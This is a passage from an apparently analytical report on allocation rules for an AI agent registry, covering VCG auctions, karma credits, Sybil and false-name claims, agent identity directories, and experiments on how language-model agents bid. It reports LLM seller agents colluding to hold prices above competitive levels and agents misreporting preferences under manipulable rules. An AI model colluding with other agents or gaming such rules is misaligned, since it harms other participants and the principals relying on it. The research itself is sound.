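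Other fields were just as unreliable. Contact names included "John Smith" and "Sue Q. Public", and dozens of entries used the sample name that came with the radio's software. Hundreds of radios were registered without a telephone number. If one of them had disrupted a television signal, the FCC would have had trouble finding whoever was responsible.

The broadcasters suggested three motives for the false records: worry about revealing a location, a wish to use more channels than the rules allowed, and laziness. According to Telecompetitor, the Wireless Innovation Alliance, an industry group, replied that the records were test entries that didn't correspond to real radios and that no interference had occurred.

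The records partly support the alliance. More than 80 entries had the contact name "Meld test", and one used an equipment number that the FCC had used for testing software. But the databases were still partly at fault, because nobody looking at the records could reliably separate the tests from the real radios. The broadcasters also had an interest in keeping other users off television frequencies, and they conceded in their petition that the harm was not yet widespread.

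The FCC responded by requiring new fixed radios to find their own position, send it to the database automatically and recheck it daily (*Unlicensed White Space Devices*, 2019). Previously, a professional installer could enter the coordinates by hand. A radio deep inside a building may use an external receiver if that receiver is approved for use with the radio and connected securely. Installers can still enter the antenna's height by hand, because satellite positioning measures height less accurately.

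The FCC did less to prevent false identities. Its earlier proposal, *Unlicensed White Space Devices* (2016), would have required databases to confirm each contact's email address and telephone number before giving a radio channels. The FCC dropped this requirement from the final rule as too burdensome, and noted that the databases already rejected obviously false details. It also let owners keep using older radios without automatic positioning, because there were few of them. The changes therefore removed the easiest way to enter a false location on a new radio, but an owner could still give a plausible false name.

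### Which lies came from the rule?

The airlines stayed silent because the old slot procedure made an honest airline wait longer than a quiet one. The 80% rules rewarded pointless flights and computing, and the ITU's order of priority rewards inflated filings. In each case, a participant that behaved as the designers had hoped would have lost out to one that didn't. By contrast, false entries in the white-space databases brought most users little or no benefit, and the databases' main fault was that they accepted almost any entry.

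Ration-by-schedule worked because it relied on a timetable that airlines had published weeks before anyone knew about the weather. A registry for AI agents will seldom have such a record, since an agent may not know what it needs until minutes beforehand. The registry could use each principal's past consumption instead, but principals would then have a reason to waste resources now to protect their future share, as airlines do with seasonal slots.

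Compression would be easier to copy. An agent that gave back an hour on a busy machine could receive in exchange the hour previously held by the agent that took its place. But this would reward only principals with another job waiting, just as airline A gained only because it had a second flight. A principal with a single job would need something else, such as a credit towards a later claim. The credit would have to be worth less than the original claim cost, or agents would reserve machines just to hand them back.

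Checking whether a reserved resource is in use would work less well for agents than it did for airlines. A nearly empty flight still costs fuel and a crew, whereas an agent can keep a machine busy by rerunning the same tests. If the registry charged for computing time, this would at least cost the principal money.

Deadlines could work better for agents than for satellites. The ITU has to wait years because satellites take years to build. An agent can usually start work within seconds, so a registry could end its lease if it hasn't begun within a minute. An inflated claim would then block others only briefly, unless the agent kept renewing it or claimed again under another name.

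Automatic reporting solved much of the location problem because a radio can measure its own position. But no instrument can measure how urgent a job is or what a delay would cost, so a registry has to give participants a good reason to report honestly, find a way to check their reports, or work without that information.

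## Which allocation rules make honest reporting pay?

An allocation rule is strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Under such a rule, participants don't need to guess what their rivals will do, and the registry can use their reports without checking each one.

Formally, suppose that participant i values each outcome x at vᵢ(x) and sends the registry a report bᵢ, which may be false. From all the reports, b, the rule selects an outcome x(b) and charges the participant a payment pᵢ(b), which may be zero. The participant is left with uᵢ(b) = vᵢ(x(b)) − pᵢ(b). The rule is strategyproof if

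uᵢ(vᵢ, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ)

for every participant, every true value vᵢ, every possible report bᵢ and every set of reports b₋ᵢ from the others. Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021), in *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, also describe a weaker standard, under which honesty is best only if everyone else is honest. A registry open to strangers needs the stronger one, because under the weaker one a single suspected liar could be reason enough to lie.

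### Three familiar rules

Under first come, first served, participants would have no reason to misreport what they want if the registry drew the order by lottery, because each would do best by naming its favourite of whatever remained. But participants usually choose when to submit their claims. Seuken and colleagues conclude that if reservations are free and the airspace is congested, any strategic operator should reserve as much as it can, as early as it can. The rule can also waste value when everyone is honest, for example when a survey booked first holds up six deliveries.

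Letting agents declare their own priority is worse. If claims marked "urgent" go first and the label carries no charge or penalty, every agent has a reason to use it. The registry then has to order the urgent claims by its tie-breaking rule, and any agent that honestly reports that it can wait goes last.

Fixed equal shares are strategyproof because reports don't affect them. Max-min sharing, which spectrum systems use to divide an interference limit, wastes less and is still strategyproof if principals gain nothing from getting more than they need. If three principals need 2, 5 and 8 of a machine's 12 free hours, they get 2, 5 and 5. The third gets 5 whether it asks for 8 or 80. The first could get 4 by asking for 4, but it would have a reason to lie only if it could sell or save the extra two hours.

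Max-min sharing treats every hour as equally valuable, whether it goes to tests that will decide a product launch or to idle experiments. To allocate hours where they do the most good, the registry needs reports of what they are worth to each principal, and participants will exaggerate unless doing so leaves them worse off.

### Charging for the loss to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, takes its name from three economists who published its parts between 1961 and 1973. It charges each winner the loss that it imposes on everyone else:

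1. Each participant reports what every possible allocation is worth to it.
2. The registry chooses the allocation x* with the highest total reported value.
3. For each participant, the registry works out the best total that the others could have had if that participant had stayed away.
4. The participant pays the difference between that figure and what the others get under x*.

In symbols, pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x*). For a single item, this is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

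Suppose agent A wants a whole air corridor and values it at 10. B and C each want half, and value their halves at 6 and 7. The registry gives the corridor to B and C because their combined value, 13, is more than 10.

| Participant | Value | Others' total without it | Others' total with it | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

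If B had not taken part, A would have won and the others' total would have been 10. With B present, the others get only C's 7, so B pays the difference, 3. By the same reasoning, C pays 4.

B can't gain by lying, because its report affects whether it wins but not what it pays. B wins and pays 3 whenever it reports more than 3, so reporting 5 or 50 instead of its true value of 6 changes nothing. If it reports 2, it loses a half-corridor it values at 6 and could have had for 3. If its half were worth only 2, it could still win by reporting 6, but it would pay 3. A could win only by reporting more than 13, and would then pay 13 for a corridor worth 10.

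In general, substituting the payment into the participant's net gain gives vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ bⱼ(x*), minus a term that the participant can't influence. The sum is the participant's true value for the chosen allocation plus the values everyone else reported for it. If the participant reports honestly, the registry chooses the allocation that maximises this sum, so lying can't increase the participant's net gain.

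Under first come, first served, A would have gotten the corridor if it had claimed first, and the total would have been 10 instead of 13. With a random order of arrival, the average would be 12. But A would have a reason to claim days ahead, so a total of 10 is the more likely result.

Charging winners their own bids would also work badly. B, expecting C to bid 7, would bid just over 3. C, expecting B to bid 6, would bid just over 4. Together they would offer about 7, and A could outbid them even though the corridor is worth more to B and C together than to A.

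### Where the guarantee stops

The proof assumes that the registry finds the best allocation, which can take too long when there are many claims. Suppose the registry instead grants the highest bid first and then anything that still fits. A gets the corridor because its bid of 10 is the highest, but under the usual payment formula it owes 13, a loss of 3. It could have avoided that loss by reporting 5 and not getting the corridor. B could report 11, take its half first, leave room for C and pay only 3. Both agents would gain by lying, even though the registry applies the formula correctly.

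Under this shortcut, if each winner instead pays the lowest bid with which it would still have won, nobody who wants one fixed piece can gain by lying. A then pays 7 but still gets the corridor, so the participants get a total value of 10 instead of 13. A registry may reasonably accept that loss to get an answer in milliseconds.

Participants also have to describe their values in enough detail, but Seuken and colleagues call it impractical to ask for a value for every possible flight path. A registry can ask for a short list of options instead, but then it can only choose the best allocation among those listed.

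The payments needn't add up to zero. In the corridor example the registry collects 7, and it is hard to return that money without giving participants a reason to misreport. If the registry split the 7 equally, each participant would get about 2.33. A could then raise its refund to about 4.27 by reporting 12.9, because A would still lose but B would pay 5.9 and C 6.9. The registry can safely spend the money on its own running costs, provided that its operator doesn't profit from high payments.

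Claims that arrive over time cause a further problem. Suppose a machine has one slot at noon and another at 12:05, and the registry auctions each slot just before it starts. X values either slot at 10. Y wants only the noon slot and values it at 8. If X claims the noon slot, it wins and pays 8. If X waits for the 12:05 slot and has no rival, it pays nothing, but if a rival values that slot at 12, X gets no slot. So X again has to guess about its rivals. Seuken and colleagues warn that when demand changes over time, a registry often can't guarantee even the weaker standard of honesty.

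Bidders can also collude. If B and C both report 10, the others' total reported value is 10 with or without B, so B pays nothing, and neither does C. They would get the corridor free even if each valued its half at only 1. One principal could do this alone by claiming the two halves under two names.

### Why money helps

Strategyproof rules are rare when participants have to agree on a single outcome and no money changes hands. If at least three outcomes can win and participants may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof way to choose one from those rankings without randomness is a dictatorship, in which one fixed participant always gets its favourite. Gibbard proved this in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975.

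The agents that fought over rewriting one program in Rust, Go or TypeScript were in this position. Suppose nine users vote on the language. Four want Rust, three want Go, and two want TypeScript but prefer Go to Rust. If everyone votes honestly, Rust wins. If the two TypeScript supporters vote for Go, Go wins five to four. A better voting system would fix this case, but by the theorem it would fail in another, unless it let one voter decide the result or used a lottery.

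The theorem doesn't apply when participants can be charged, because payments rule out most rankings of outcomes. An outcome now consists of an allocation and a bill, and everybody prefers a smaller bill for the same allocation. VCG also assumes that each participant can put a price on every allocation, and that this price doesn't depend on how much money the participant has left. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cautions that VCG's guarantee is real but narrower than the slogan "mechanism design solves incentives" suggests.

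Other limits on preferences also make strategyproof rules possible. If each participant cares only about its own share, as with machines or landing slots, letting participants choose in a random order is strategyproof. If they must share a single setting, and each prefers values closer to its ideal, picking the middle report is strategyproof. Suppose three agents want a shared battery's output to be 0, 5 and 12. The first agent can't gain by claiming to want −6, because the middle report is still 5. It can change the result only by reporting more than 5, which moves the output further from 0. The weighted average that Poudel and colleagues used for their power grid isn't strategyproof.

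### Auctions for airspace

Studies of charging for airspace vary in rigour, with some relying on general argument and others on proof or simulation. Seuken and colleagues argued from economic theory and interviews with ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies. They proved no theorems and ran no tests, but identified several ways plausible rules fail.

Seuken and colleagues examined European rules that acknowledged operators might game the system but left corrections until after data had been collected. They consider this wait-and-see approach a mistake because manipulated data can look excellent. In some cities' school admissions, parents learned to rank first a good school that was also likely to accept their child, so nearly every family appeared to have got its first choice. A registry's log could be just as misleading, since a high share of granted claims may only mean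 that participants have learned which claims succeed.

Seuken and colleagues favour payments no higher than needed to encourage honest reporting, falling to zero or a nominal amount when the airspace is empty. Many of the people they interviewed worried that rich companies would buy up the best routes. Seuken and colleagues reply that a parcel company may earn only cents per delivery, so it has no reason to outbid a wedding photographer for a particular ten minutes. This is a good answer for routine flights, but a weaker one where a company would pay to keep a competitor out, a danger they also list.

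*Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (Su, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2024) presents an auction for electric air taxi landing sites and proves that it is strategyproof. Each operator lists possible routes for each of its aircraft and bids on every route. A service provider then chooses the plan that maximizes total bids minus a charge for crowding, subject to limits on arrivals, departures and parking at each site.

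VCG doesn't fit this problem directly because the aircraft are already parked. To work out how much one operator's participation harms the others, the provider would normally leave that operator out of the calculation, but its aircraft would still be taking up space. Su and colleagues therefore keep the aircraft in the calculation and set all of that operator's bids to zero.

Their rule also lets the provider favour some operators, such as newcomers, by giving their bids more weight. If B's bids counted double in the corridor example, B would win with any report above 1.5, because 2 × 1.5 + 7 = 10. It would pay that threshold, half its former price, so honest reporting would still be its best choice. The proof covers any weights fixed before the bidding starts.

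Su and colleagues also proved that an honest operator is never worse off than if it had stayed out of the auction. Both results depend on finding the exact best plan. The paper reformulates the calculation to make it faster but leaves numerical tests to later work, so it doesn't show how many aircraft a provider could handle. The proof also treats one round of bidding at a time, so an operator might still gain by holding a flight back for a later round.

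The most recent design gives up the proof to make the calculation workable. *Paying for Space* (Chakrabarti and Dixit, 2026) considers several aircraft that must pass through one corridor to land. Each reports how much weight it places on keeping to its preferred path and on avoiding hard manoeuvres. A planner then assigns each aircraft its own moving region of airspace and charges or credits it, and the aircraft can fly any path inside that region.

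Finding the best set of regions is too difficult, so the planner works in stages. It computes a set of paths that don't collide, draws boundaries between each pair of aircraft, shifts those boundaries according to each aircraft's preferences, and averages the results where two aircraft disagree. Because this may miss the best plan, Chakrabarti and Dixit call the method "incentive-aware" instead of strategyproof.

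They tested it in 70 simulated landings with three aircraft. They ran each landing once with honest reports and once with a randomly chosen aircraft exaggerating its costs a hundredfold. Without payments, lying left that aircraft better off on average, by about 240,000 units of the simulation's cost measure. With payments, honesty left it better off on average, by about 2.74 million units. Lying still left the aircraft better off in some runs, but the paper doesn't report how many. The test also used only hundredfold exaggerations. An operator that tried many small ones and kept the best might do better, so the test doesn't measure how much a careful liar could gain.

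Computation time is the more obvious obstacle. The planner has to repeat its work with each aircraft left out, which takes N² + 2N + 2 optimisations for N aircraft. The central calculation took 147 seconds for three aircraft, 347 for four and 924 for five, while the landings in the three-aircraft example took between 18 and 22 seconds. A registry could use this method only if it set prices long before the aircraft flew.

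### Credits instead of money

Registries that can't or shouldn't charge money can instead give each participant a budget of credits to spend only on the registry's resources. A participant that exaggerates its urgency today will then have fewer credits left when something really is urgent.

The best-developed version uses credits called karma. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), users acquire karma only by yielding the resource to someone else, so personal wealth doesn't matter. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) illustrates the idea with three cars that meet two at a time, and only one can go first. In the first meeting, a car in a hurry bids 6 credits and goes ahead of a car that is in no rush and bids 2. In the next, the car that gave way is now in a hurry, so it bids 6 and goes ahead of the third car. Each car gets priority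 when it needs it most, and nobody has to judge whose errand matters more.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) gives a formal rule. A user's bids can't exceed its balance. If a resource has c places, the c highest bidders get them, and each pays the lowest winning bid. Suppose four agents with 10 credits each bid 6, 4, 3 and 1 for two places on a machine. The first two win and pay 4 each. If the registry then divides those 8 credits equally among all four agents, each winner has 8 credits and each loser has 12. The total is still 40, so the agents can repeat this process indefinitely.

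This rule isn't strategyproof. The agent that bid 4 had to spend the full 4 credits, but could have won by bidding just over 3. It's also unclear what an honest bid would be, because a credit is worth only what it will buy later, which depends on everybody's future needs. The 2022 paper acknowledges that rational users' behaviour under karma is hard to predict, and models it as a game played over time in a large population. Karma discourages exaggeration by using up an agent's credits, which is weaker protection than a rule under which exaggeration never helps.

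Credits encourage honest reporting only if the participant expects to return. An agent with one job left should bid its whole balance, however trivial the job, because leftover credits are worthless to it. Many AI agents exist for a single task, so a registry would have to give the credits to their principals, who will have other tasks later.

They also work badly when needs differ widely. A drone company may make thousands of flights a day and a photographer one flight a month, so equal budgets would leave the company with far too few credits. Seuken and colleagues explain why no other way of setting budgets is safe. If the registry bases budgets on stated needs, participants overstate them. If it bases them on past flights, companies fly pointlessly to earn a bigger budget, as airlines have done to keep their landing slots. If participants can buy more credits, the registry is charging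 money after all.

Credits are more promising when participants return regularly and have fairly similar needs. American food banks use them to bid for donated food, and teams inside one company could use them to share a computing budget. The "air credits" of Maheshwari and colleagues also depend on repeat participation, because an operator will accept a delay to save credits only if it expects to bid again.

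### Do AI agents report honestly?

Strategyproofness guarantees that honesty is the best choice, but participants still have to recognise this, and people often don't. In second-price auctions, they tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that most language models that don't bid honestly bid too little instead.

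Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, examined why. They ran second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a random value between $0 and $49. Four older models bid an average of $0.50 to $5.30 below their values. The models wrote short plans before bidding, and the most common idea in these plans was to bid just under the item's value to keep a profit margin. That is sensible if winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only increases the risk of losing.

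How the auction was presented made a large difference. When a clock raised the price step by step and each model only chose whether to stay in, the average shortfall was between $0.10 and $1.20. In the sealed auction, telling models plainly that their bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking models to think about their opponents' bids raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. Telling them to be averse to risk raised it to $4.71, which matters because a principal might well tell an agent to be careful with money.

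Newer models mostly don't need the help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the honest bid by an average of only 3 cents. But when Zhu and colleagues reworded the rules to describe the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly honestly to missing by an average of $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly worked out the best strategy for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A registry should therefore test its exact wording on the models that will use it.

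Albayaydh and Zhao found a similar split between models. In 30 VCG-style auctions with each of two models, one bid its exact value every time and the other did so only once. The second model's bids were close enough that the right bidder still won every auction. Small errors can change the winner only when two values are nearly equal, and then little is lost by picking the wrong bidder.

These auctions reward honesty, so they can't show whether an agent would stay honest if lying got it a better result. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) included rules that can reward lying. Five agents, using GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked five places at companies, high schools or nurseries. No money was involved, and every agent knew the others' preferences.

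Under deferred acceptance, each agent applies to its first choice, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and rejected agents apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. An agent loses nothing by trying for a popular place first, so the rule is strategyproof for applicants, meaning that they can't gain by misreporting their preferences. Under the Boston rule, each acceptance is final. An agent rejected by its first choice may find that its second choice is already taken, so it can gain by naming a safer place first.

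Hoshino and colleagues compared agents with earlier results for people on two sets of preferences. Under deferred acceptance, the agents told the truth 95% of the time on average, compared with about 55% for people. Across the whole experiment, the agents were least truthful under the Boston rule. They thus seem to respond to incentives, and their honesty under one rule isn't evidence of honesty under another.

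The agents' behavior only partly matched the theory. Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90% under top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, in which participants exchange places. Agents were also less truthful when the researchers described the same problem as a job market instead of as school or nursery admissions.

The allocation rule also affects when agents bid. Shah and colleagues simulated an eBay-like marketplace with language-model bidders. When auctions ended at a fixed time, the bidders placed 63% of the decisive bids in the last period. When a late bid extended the auction, the share fell to 7%. A registry that closes each round at a fixed time is likely to receive a rush of claims just before the deadline.

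Agents in other experiments learned to match prices, and letting agents message one another can also undermine an auction. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that could message one another tried to coordinate more often than sellers that couldn't, and kept their asking prices above the competitive level. Buyers faced these higher asking prices even though the sellers that communicated made less total profit over 30 rounds.

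*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) raises a more basic objection. VCG assumes that each participant has one fixed set of values, but the same model can report incompatible preferences when its instructions are worded differently. The paper proves that if values depend on the prompt in this way, then for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts makes honesty a losing strategy. This is a serious problem if the values are supposed to be the model's own. If the values are the principal's, they don't change with the prompt, and reporting them truthfully is still the best strategy under VCG, but the agent may report them wrongly.

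### Whose money is it?

VCG works because a participant that exaggerates has to pay for it, but an AI agent normally pays with its principal's money. If its developers trained it to finish tasks and it isn't held to a budget, a high price may not deter it.

Suppose A's agent overbids in order to fly, reporting 20 for the corridor that A values at 10. It wins and completes its task, but A pays 13 and ends up 3 worse off. Suppose instead that B's agent, told to save money, reports 2. A then wins, and B and C each miss a gain of 3, although C's agent did nothing wrong. A principal therefore doesn't bear all the losses from its agent's mistakes, so how well users' agents bid matters to a registry.

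*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) gives an idea of what such mistakes cost. It gave small reasoning models a table of the chances of winning at each possible bid, based on eBay prices, and made winners pay what they bid. In one setting, wrong answers lost between 7% and 17% of the surplus that a simple calculator would have earned. For several models, more than half of that loss came from choosing the highest bid in the table. Under a strategyproof rule, the agent would not need to do this calculation and would only have to report its principal's value.

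The principal still has to supply that value, and few people know what an hour on a test machine is worth to them. A maximum price is easier to give. Under VCG, an agent can safely bid that maximum, because it will never pay more and will often pay less. A daily spending limit also contains the damage from a faulty agent. However, it brings back some of the difficulties of credits, because an agent with a limited budget may save money for later jobs.

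Reporting the true maximum is safe only if the registry's operator is honest. An operator that saw B's bid of 6 could invent a rival claim that raised B's payment from 3 to just under 6, and keep the difference. B could not tell the invented claim from a real one. A rising-clock auction gives the operator less to exploit, because the price stops when the last rival leaves and the winner never reveals how much more it would have paid.

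## How can a registry check who is claiming and whether the claim is true?

Under a strategyproof rule, honest reporting is a participant's best strategy only if each participant takes part once. A principal that registers under several names can gain without misstating its needs. A claim that a participant makes under an extra identity is called a false-name claim, and the use of many such identities is called a Sybil attack.

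### More names, bigger shares

A claimant can easily exploit max-min sharing by registering under several names. When three claimants want 2, 5 and 8 of 12 available units, they get 2, 5 and 5. If the third registers as two claimants that want 4 each, the first still gets 2, and the remaining 10 units are split equally among three names, at about 3.3 each. The third claimant then holds about 6.7 units, and the second drops from 5 to about 3.3. With four names that ask for 2 each, the third would get all 8 units it wanted and leave the second with 2.

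Sharing in proportion to demand removes this temptation, because the third claimant gets 8/15 of the 12 units, or 6.4, whether it files one claim of 8 or four of 2. De Frutos (1999) proved in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that proportional sharing is the only rule under which nobody gains by splitting a claim or by merging claims with others.

The proof concerns creditors of a bankrupt firm, whose claims a court can check. A registry may have only the claimants' word for what they need. If the third claimant reported a need of 80 instead of 8, proportional sharing would give it about 11 of the 12 units. Proportional sharing therefore requires the registry to verify how much each claimant needs, although a claimant gains nothing by posing as several. Under equal shares, exaggerating a need gains nothing but posing as several claimants does, so the registry has to verify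 who is asking.

Lotteries have the same weakness as equal shares, because a principal with ten names has ten tickets.

### Bidding against yourself

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments charge each winner for the loss it causes the other participants, so they fail when some of those participants are the winner using other names.

Suppose A values a whole air corridor at 10 and D values it at 4. D would lose if it bid honestly, so it poses as D1, which bids 10 for the left half, and D2, which bids 10 for the right half. Their total of 20 beats A's 10, so they win. Without D1, the other bidders' total would be 10, whether A got the corridor or D2 got half of it. With D1 present, their total is still 10, because D2 wins its half. D1 pays nothing because its presence doesn't reduce that total, and D2 pays nothing for the same reason. D gets the whole corridor free, although A values it more.

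A bidder can also use a false name and then abandon it. In an example adapted from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), one bidder offers $100 for the whole corridor, another offers $40 for the left half, and a third values the right half at $20. The third would lose if it bid honestly, so it enters under two names, bidding $100 for the left half with one and $60 for the right half with the other. Both bids win, and the bidder owes $40 under the first name but nothing under the second. It then stops answering messages to the first name and keeps the right half for free. An AI agent that exists for a single task would look the same as an abandoned name, since both stop replying.

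A cleverer payment rule can't fully solve this. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that no auction of several items can always choose the most valuable allocation and also make false names useless. The argument is short enough to follow with numbers:

1. Two bidders want different halves of the corridor and value them at 10 each. A rival wants the whole corridor and values it at 12. The two bidders should win. Either could have won with a bid just over 2, so a strategyproof rule can't charge either of them more than about 2.
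2. Now a single bidder values each half at 10. The rule can't charge it more than about 4 for both halves, or it would pose as the two bidders in step 1.
3. Finally, a bidder values each half at only 3, or 6 for both. The rival, at 12, should win. But if this bidder reports 10 for each half, it wins and pays about 4, a gain of about 2 from lying.

A rule that gets the first two cases right therefore gets the third wrong.

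All these examples involve something worth more whole than in pieces. Yokoo and colleagues also showed that VCG is safe when participants want identical items and value each extra one no more than the last. Hours on interchangeable machines may fit that description. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* adds that this safety depends on the other players' combined valuation, so a cheat can profit when a rival needs a complete set. A corridor, or a group of files that an agent has to change together, would still be vulnerable.

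### What the safe rules give up

The simplest rule that defeats false names sells everything to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. A better version, which Conitzer and Yokoo describe, gives the highest bidder only the items it needs, then goes down the list of bids and grants each one that doesn't overlap with an earlier winner's. Each winner pays the highest competing bid that includes any of its items. Under this rule D1 and D2 would owe 10 each, a total of 20 for a corridor that D values at 4.

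This safety leads to worse allocations. A would win the corridor with its bid of 10 even against two honest bidders who valued the halves at 6 and 7. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any false-name-proof auction of m items in the worst case achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value. For two items that is two thirds, and for 99 items it is 2%. Worst cases may be rare, but a registry with thousands of resources would have little guarantee of allocating them well.

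Voting suffers most from false names. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that when there are two options, the best false-name-proof vote adopts an option if everyone supports it and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 agents want one option and one agent wants the other, each option has a 50% chance. A registry shouldn't let agents vote on anything important unless it knows who owns them.

Two compromises look more practical. If an extra identity costs money, a rule can limit how much each one is worth. For instance, if each additional vote raised an option's chance of winning by one percentage point, a false vote would be worthwhile only to someone who could get an identity for less than 1% of the prize.

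The registry can also check identities selectively. It looks for groups of claims that a single owner could have profited from submitting under different names, and asks at least two members of each group to prove who they are. D could answer for D1 or D2, but not both. The registry would remove the name that didn't answer and run the auction again. D's remaining name could then only tie with A, and if it won the tie, it would owe 10 for half of a corridor that D values at 4. Conitzer and Yokoo report that asking two members of every such group is necessary and sufficient to make false names pointless. Most honest participants would never have to show documents, but the method works only if D can't obtain a second set.

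### How much does another identity cost?

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that without a trusted authority to vouch that different names belong to different owners, an attacker can almost always present extra names. Testing each participant's resources instead, such as with a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for a minute, doesn't solve this, because an attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in that minute and pass as 1,000 participants. The registry also has to test all participants at the same time, or one machine can pass the tests one after another under any number of names. Having existing members vouch for new ones fails once an attacker controls enough members to meet the required number of vouchers, because it can then admit as many more as it likes.

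These limits are especially severe for AI agents, since the largest principals own data centres and the smallest rent a few minutes of computing. An authority is a better but incomplete solution. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but Douceur didn't say how to ensure that the authority gives each entity exactly one identity.

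Many services settle for making identities expensive, for example by requiring a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) shows why an identity often costs less than the designers think. Suppose a phone number costs K and can support m accounts, and each account costs a further c to set up. A single account on its own number costs K + c, but each account costs only K/m + c when the number is fully used. If a number costs $1.00 and supports five accounts, and setup costs $0.10 per account, the cost of an identity falls from $1.10 to $0.30.

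Attackers use the same phone number for several accounts. Maleki and colleagues cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts were linked to phone numbers with five or more accounts. Using published prices, they calculated that estimating costs per account overstated what an attacker would pay by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also examined Tor, an anonymity network in which volunteers run relays that pass on traffic. Tor raised its limit from two relays per internet address to eight. In their model, this reduced the cost of controlling a quarter of the relays that serve as directories for Tor's hidden websites by 8% to 72%, depending on how expensive addresses were compared with relays.

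Making phone numbers more expensive would also burden honest people, who need one number for one account. A sufficiently low cap on accounts per number stops attackers from spreading the price of a number across many accounts, at no extra cost to honest people. A registry for agents could apply the same reasoning to company registrations, payment cards or any other proof it accepts.

### What do agent directories verify?

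Several existing schemes give AI agents names or credentials. The table draws mainly on *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* by Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on AGNTCY and NANDA, two of the schemes they compare.

| Scheme | What it verifies | What it leaves to the publisher's word |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry, a public list of tools that agents can use | The publisher controls a particular GitHub account and, for names based on a web domain, that domain | What the tool does, since the registry stores a description and no code |
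| A2A Agent Cards, with which agents advertise their services to each other | The card came from the website at its address | The agent's skills and everything else on the card |
| AGNTCY, a distributed directory | Who signed a record, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the agent has the skills in the record |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a directory for companies | The agent has an entry in the company's own directory, which can control its access | Whether what it asks for is necessary |
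| NANDA, an index of signed facts about agents | Which authority signed each fact, and whether it has since withdrawn it | Whether that authority checked the fact properly |
| ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain | The agent has a stable entry of its own | Whether two entries have different owners |

Checking a signature or web certificate can expose impersonation, such as an agent falsely claiming to come from a certain bank. NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes, and its design lets an authority withdraw one almost at once, so a registry could quickly stop accepting a hijacked agent.

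None of these methods shows how many owners are behind a group of agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents that appear independent actually are. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity. Checking these agents one at a time finds nothing wrong, because every signature is genuine and every record is intact.

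*Toward Web 4.0* suggests that agents could prove they are distinct from one another through a fingerprint of the underlying model, a statement from the operator, or money held as security. The fingerprint seems the weakest of these, because thousands of principals use the same model and a single principal can easily use several. A registry also can't use the methods that check whether an online account belongs to a unique human, such as an eye scan, because an agent has no body to scan.

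Other work aims to make the descriptions more reliable. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype directory that links each version of an agent to evidence of what it can do and keeps a permanent log of whether the agent is active, retired or revoked. This would help someone choose an agent to hire, but it would help a deconfliction registry less, because a capable agent can still reserve a machine it doesn't need.

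Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, list checking Agent Cards at large scale as an open question. They also point out a drawback of the A2A design, which lets agents work together without revealing their plans, tools or instructions. Companies like this secrecy because it protects their methods, but it makes it harder to verify what an agent did and decide who is liable.

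### Count principals

A registry should set its limits per principal, so that a principal gains nothing by starting more agents. In the 12-unit example, the registry would add up the claims from all of the third principal's agents, grant 5 units in total, and let the principal divide them.

The number of agents can far exceed the number of people behind them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of about 88 agents per owner, although the researchers may have missed some owners. If a registry gave every agent an equal share of a resource, a newcomer with one agent would get about 1/88 of what the average owner got.

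In some markets, a single participant becomes less able to gain by lying as more join. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) proves that, in one such market, this protection extends to principals, who can each control several identities, only if each principal's share of all identities shrinks towards zero. A principal that always controls a tenth of the identities can keep moving prices in its favour, however large the market becomes. The paper also derives a cost per identity above which creating extra ones stops being profitable.

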